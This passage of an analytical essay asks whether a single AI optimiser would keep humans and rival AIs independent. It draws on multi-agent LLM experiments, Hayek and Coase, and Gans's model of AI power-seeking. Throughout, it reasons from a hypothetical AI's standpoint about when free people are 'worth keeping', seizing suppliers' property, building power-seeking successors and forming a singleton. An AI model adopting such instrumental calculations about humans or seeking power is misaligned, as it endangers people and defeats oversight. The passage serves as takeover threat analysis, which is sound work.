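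Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment showing how discussion can reduce variety. Five copies of a small Llama model answered difficult multiple-choice questions. All five gave the same wrong answer 2.4 per cent of the time when they answered separately, and 16.4 per cent of the time after debating. Zollman's hospitals could also all settle on a wrong answer by relying too early on one unlucky trial.

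The copies were even worse at combining evidence. In another task, five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate and only some of the facts that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The five agents rarely told each other everything they knew, and after a debate they chose correctly only 18.2 per cent of the time, which was worse than guessing.

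A single operator ran both the team and the lone agent in every test, so none of the tests compares one owner with many. Independent AIs would also have to exchange messages, and they might have reasons to hide things, so communication overhead is not an argument for independence. The models and teams were also weaker than the best now available. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, while hundreds cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

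### Do different models make different mistakes?

If an optimiser's copies share too many errors, it might benefit from AIs that someone else has trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much variety different models provide, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349.

In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the larger collection, which had more answers to choose from, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked at random.

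Agreeing more often than random guessing would predict doesn't by itself show that models are unusually alike, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and people would probably also agree more often than chance. But the pattern is still worrying for anyone who relies on variety among models, because more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often than models from different companies in the smaller collection, and 7 points more often in the larger one.

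Shared errors also affect AIs that judge other AIs. Models that graded other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. An optimiser that bought a second evaluator from a rival company might therefore get less protection against errors than it expected.

Separate owners don't solve this problem if they all use similar tools. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used one of 20 language models, picked at random, about 20 per cent got none, because the firms repeatedly overlooked the same people.

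Mixing models may not help even when they make different mistakes. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model. Their errors were less alike, but their voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches. The mixed teams with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Those that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

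The likely reason is that increasing variety can reduce ability. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority answer is right 78 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single model that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the three are each right 75 per cent of the time, their majority answer is right 84 per cent of the time, which is better than the single model.

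People may provide more variety than additional models do. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. That suggests an AI could learn something from people that it could not learn from rival AIs. But more varied ideas are not necessarily more useful, and the study doesn't show that people would discover things that a much more capable AI had missed.

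### Free, or only studied?

Human variety protects people only if the AI can't get the same benefit using fewer resources. It could read what people have already written, train models to imitate different kinds of people, or keep a small group of researchers under its control.

How much an AI gains from people's discoveries depends on what people add to the best team it could build without them. Suppose the AI gives up 1 unit of resources a year by leaving people free, and their discoveries are worth 5 units a year to it. If it had no other searchers, people would be well worth keeping. But if AIs under its control could make 90 per cent of the same discoveries using 0.1 units, free people would add only 0.5 units, less than the AI gives up by leaving them free. If those AIs could make only half of the discoveries, people would add 2.5 units and would again be worth keeping.

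This figure also depends on how many people there are. If each independent climber has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the highest peak, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 90 climbers will reach it, so an optimiser would gain little from adding a billion more. Rare discoveries are a better reason to keep a large population. If each independent searcher has a one in a million chance of making a discovery, there is only a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a million searchers will make it.

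Outsiders would be most valuable if all the AI's copies shared a blind spot, because adding more copies would never remove it. One person might notice something that a billion copies had missed. But once the AI understood how that person had noticed it, it could train some of its copies to think the same way. It would have a lasting reason to keep people only if it expected to continue having blind spots that they could find.

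An optimiser could study differently trained AIs more easily than people. If it obtained a rival's weights, it could run the rival in a closed system, test its reasoning and switch it off afterwards. A free rival might supply the same ideas, but it could also compete for resources or attack, so the optimiser would usually prefer the contained copy. People are harder to copy, and their ideas may depend on living fairly ordinary lives, in which they meet problems no experimenter thought to set. If so, the optimiser would have a reason to leave them some choices as well as provide food and shelter.

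Free people could also pursue projects that the AI wrongly considered worthless, much as a few dissenters kept studying the link between bacteria and ulcers. An AI that took seriously the chance that it was wrong might therefore let some searchers spend a budget without its approval. But it could give that budget to AIs it had trained to disagree with it, and it would have no reason to allow a project that might threaten its control.

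## What does it cost one optimiser to run everything?

An AI that did all its own exploring would still have to run the mines, power stations and factories that supplied its searchers. It would need to know what was happening in each one and have workers there that did what it wanted. Economists have studied both problems for about a century, often by asking whether a government could plan a whole economy.

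### The planner and the price of tin

In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not run an economy efficiently because, without private owners, there would be no market prices for machines and factories. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that no board could get that information.

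Hayek grants that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he says they lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, who has surplus stock, or which steamer is about to sail half empty. These facts are lost when officials compile statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality. A planner could make one plan and keep to it if nothing changed, but circumstances change every day, so Hayek wants the "man on the spot" to decide.

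But the man on the spot also needs to know how his decisions fit in with everyone else's, and Hayek thinks he can learn enough from prices. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. Tin users don't need to know which of these has happened. The price rises, so they use less tin and look for substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people cut back on tin, although nobody has ordered them to and hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

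Some invented figures show how little each user needs to know. Two workshops gain the following amounts from each ton of tin they use in a week:

| | First ton | Second ton | Third ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Can maker | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If four tons of tin are available and the price is 4.5, each workshop buys two. If a mine then floods and only two tons are available, each workshop buys one at a price of 7.5. In both cases, the tin goes to its most valuable uses, and neither workshop has to know about the mine or the other workshop.

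A single AI could use the same method. Hayek himself says that even one mind with all the facts would have to give each scarce resource a numerical value, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. An AI could put a copy of itself in charge of each workshop and send both copies a price for tin. Copies with the same goal would have no reason to exaggerate how much tin they need, whereas independent owners would if they didn't have to pay for it.

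Hayek's objection to socialism was separate from Mises's worry about incentives, according to the economics website Econlib. Hayek thought the planners would still lack the information they needed even if everyone worked as hard as they could. Loyal copies of an AI would remove the incentive problem, but they would help with Hayek's problem only if they could learn what local people know.

### Can AI learn what a café manager knows?

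In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say that AI able to do all human mental work would weaken Hayek's argument by turning local knowledge into data that can be transmitted and by letting the centre process far more of it.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify exactly how much. She will put in more effort if she owns the café, because her knowledge will then earn her something even if she falls out with headquarters. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, it is better that she owns the café.

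If AI can extract the knowledge from sales records and recordings of people at work, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café. Whether it should do so depends on two numbers. Let λ be how many times more the manager's effort adds when headquarters coordinates her café with another one. Let α be the fraction of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is more efficient if

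λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can also be better when λ is lower, because headquarters has more reason to invest in cafés it owns.

With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

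λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still one half. Coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 6 if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, but only by about 1.5 if it can keep track of all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since a model can read thousands of pages at once and look up whatever else it needs.

Some companies centralised decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its computers were generating each store's orders. The four largest American retailers' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These cases show that a central system can take over many local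 decisions, but Walmart still bought its goods from independent manufacturers.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also travel from headquarters to the local manager, since headquarters often knows more about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. This is a good reply if many people have access to powerful AI that stays under human control. It matters less for a single optimiser, which could learn from the restaurant without sharing its own knowledge.

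Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge may stay local, such as physical skills, rare cases with little data, and unusual personal tastes. But in their model, local knowledge favours local ownership because owners have more reason to learn. A copy of the AI that shared its goal would make the effort to learn without owning anything. Tastes are a partial exception, because people may reveal them best by choosing freely. This exception matters for a goal such as selling things to people, but not for one such as calculating digits of pi.

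### Planners and markets made of AI agents

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* tested planning against competition using language models. In one arrangement, the smartest model did the whole task alone. In another, that model acted as a manager and divided the task among other models. In the third, a market, models bid for the chance to attempt the task. The manager arrangement cost four times as much as the market and did worse. The market roughly matched the smartest model working alone, even though the bidders judged their own abilities poorly.

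A comment at Strange Loop Canon suggests that a manager has to divide the task before anyone starts, and if it does this badly, good workers can't make up for it. Independent bidders don't all have to follow the same mistaken plan.

Other readers thought the comparison was unfair because only the market seemed to have a judge that checked answers and allowed another attempt. Such a judge could have helped the other arrangements too. The author replied that he was looking for a good way to organise a given set of models, and that even this simple version worked well. He also agreed that a manager would do well on familiar tasks that are easy to divide.

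The result may therefore show the value of checking and retrying more than that of prices. It is also weak evidence for leaving others independent, because one experimenter ran all three arrangements, and an optimiser could likewise run a market among its own models whenever that worked better than giving orders.

### Why firms stop growing

Companies already do a good deal of central planning. Employees usually move to another department because a manager told them to, not because the other department outbid the first. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms work this way, even though markets can also coordinate people, because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. They may also want a long-term contract before they know exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this, because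 the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

The same reasoning could seem to recommend one giant firm, but Coase thinks that growth eventually raises a firm's own costs:

- organising each additional transaction becomes harder;
- the people in charge make more mistakes about where to use resources;
- some workers or suppliers charge a large firm more, because they would rather deal with a small one.

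Suppose a firm spends an extra £5 on searching and negotiating for each different part it buys from outside. Organising production inside the firm costs £3 for the tenth part, £5 for the hundredth and £12 for the thousandth. The firm should make about a hundred different parts and buy the rest. Bylund (2014) traces this theory of the firm to the debate about socialist planning and suggests one could read it as a defence of planning.

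An AI could copy itself to make another manager for every factory, which would greatly reduce the burden on each manager. The managers would still have to keep each other informed, and in experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, larger teams spent more of their effort on communication. If copies could merge what they had learned, they might avoid much of that communication.

Mistakes about where to use resources would be harder to correct, because copies of a manager share its errors. An inspector could catch a copy that had stopped following the plan, but it would not recognise a bad plan if it shared the error behind it.

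Human workers ask for extra pay to work in a large organisation. An AI that used copies of itself instead would mostly avoid this cost, though the copies would still need chips and energy.

AI could also reduce the cost of using markets, which makes its effect on the size of firms hard to predict. If the cost of organising a task internally fell from £5 to £2 while the cost of buying it fell from £5 to £1, firms would shrink. So cheap central control isn't enough to make a law-abiding AI bring everything in-house. An AI that could seize its suppliers' property would have a third option that firms in Coase's theory lack.

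Replacing every supplier would also remove a safeguard. Coase notes that people can return to the open market if a firm organises them badly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets as a backstop for planning within firms. It adds that better computers keep solving larger planning problems, which weakens the argument that only markets can solve them. But a planner that had replaced every supplier would have no outside results to compare with its own. Making its own factories compete would only partly make up for this, because the planner would still judge them.

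### Gans's cautious paperclip maker

Even an AI that knew everything it needed to know would have to trust whatever carried out its plans. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans describes a case where this problem is serious enough to stop an AI from seeking power. The AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and operates in a version of Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, where the strong can take anything the weak have.

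If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. But a new AI starts with no strength and has to use resources to gain it. Suppose there are ten people, each slightly stronger than the last, and each holds 10 units of resources. If the AI uses 6 units to become strong enough to rob each person, it gains 4 units every time, so it robs all ten. If each of the three strongest people took 15 units to overcome, it would stop after seven, because robbing the eighth would use more than it gained. The AI also owns nothing at first, so it needs some way to get its first resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine it persuading people or trading services with them.

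Two further assumptions change the result. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals. Gans defends this by citing the advantages of dividing mental work, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. The second is that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.

Gans then asks when creating an AI is dangerous for its creator. He says there is a *control problem* if

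- the creator and the new AI have different interests;
- the new AI wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker than the creator hold;
- the new AI will be stronger than the creator.

A paperclip maker that switches on an AI specialised in gaining power faces the same problem as people who switch on a powerful paperclip maker. The specialist's only goal is to become more powerful, so it takes the paperclip maker's resources as well as everyone else's. A rule that it must hand over anything it doesn't need wouldn't help, because it can use every resource to gain more power. The paperclip maker can make some paperclips without the specialist and none with it, so it never switches the specialist on.

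A paperclip-making AI can safely create research AIs, such as one that works out how to turn wood products into metal for paperclips. These research AIs have no power, so the paperclip maker can withhold resources from them. They also won't create an AI that specialises in gaining power, because it would take their resources too. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker will remain unable to take anything by force, so it will get its resources through voluntary trade and leave people no worse off.

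### When would the AI take the risk?

Gans doubts that the AI could solve the problem by building a specialist that wanted to supply it with resources for paperclips. The specialist would have to stop once it had gained enough power, but it could never be certain that nobody would need it again. It might therefore keep itself running and go on gathering power, using resources that the AI wanted for paperclips.

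This answer assumes that the AI is about as bad as people are at giving other AIs the right goals. If it could build a specialist that reliably shared its goal, the two would have no conflict of interest and there would be no control problem. The argument also wouldn't apply to an AI that could improve itself directly without changing its goal. Gans accepts that such an AI might take everything. He says his paper can't settle whether one is possible, and he doesn't offer the paper as a reason for complacency.

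The AI could gain from using a specialist without being sure of its loyalty. In Gans's model the specialist is certain to betray the AI, but suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips without the specialist, 10,000 with a loyal one and none with a disloyal one. If it values every paperclip equally, it should use the specialist when the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. If it values 10,000 paperclips only twice as much as 100, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Gans's argument is therefore weakest for an AI with an insatiable goal, which is the kind he set out to explain.

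The AI's caution might also be temporary. It could have its research AIs study how to make loyal successors, then build the specialist once they succeeded. This would give people more time, but the AI would become dangerous when it had solved the control problem for itself.

The assumption about specialists in power is doubtful too. Research into better robots, computer security or energy could make an AI stronger even if none of its parts wanted power. An AI with rivals might also be unable to wait, because refusing to build a specialist would not protect its resources if it expected a less careful AI to build one first.

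Finally, Gans assumes that the AI understands all the consequences of improving itself. People have built AIs without being sure that they could control them, and an AI might do the same. It could then lose control of what it built, which would be bad for it and probably no better for people.

### Four years to the nearest star

Distance forces a central controller to delegate even if it knows how to plan and can build loyal workers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that landers and rovers on Mars must act for themselves because signals are delayed. They give similar reasons for local control in combat drones and financial trading, where milliseconds can matter.

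The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away. An AI there would wait about eight and a half years for headquarters to answer a question. If it found an asteroid heading for its power station, it would have to decide for itself what to do.

Communication delay could matter on Earth as well if the AI thinks fast enough. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world. To an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, that would feel like almost 19 hours, so it would be unlikely to want to consult a distant central controller about every small decision.

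The AI could leave remote decisions to a copy of itself with the same goal, much the same knowledge and instructions for likely emergencies. The copy would see local facts that the original couldn't, and would use them roughly as the original would have. The two could disagree for years about what was happening while sharing the same goal. Together they could still be a singleton, even though neither could control the other from day to day.

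Delay makes strangers less attractive as partners than loyal copies, which would keep an agreement without the threat of punishment. If a stranger near the other star breaks an agreement, the news takes more than four years to arrive, and any punishment takes at least as long to travel back. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a punishment of 100 units would count as only about 41 to the stranger when it decided whether to cheat.

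Copies might not stay loyal for ever. Damage could change a copy's goal, though the copy could reduce this risk by storing the goal in several places. If three records each had a 1 per cent chance of damage, independently of one another, at least two would be damaged only about 3 times in 10,000. A copy that learns something new and reinterprets its goal is harder to guard against. Some goals would make the copies rivals from the start. If an AI wants to own as many stamps as possible itself, an exact copy will also want to own them itself.

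An optimiser that couldn't prevent such conflicts would face a version of Gans's problem, because a copy with a whole star's energy might become as strong as its creator. The optimiser might send only simple machines, agree terms with its copies before they left, or stay at home. It would later have to bargain with a distant copy only if that copy had become strong enough to resist it.

The same would be true of any strangers already living near the other star. If they could defend themselves, the AI might trade with them as it might with any strong neighbour. Their distance might also protect them, because an attack would be slow and require a lot of resources. But distance would not protect people from an AI whose computers were on Earth.
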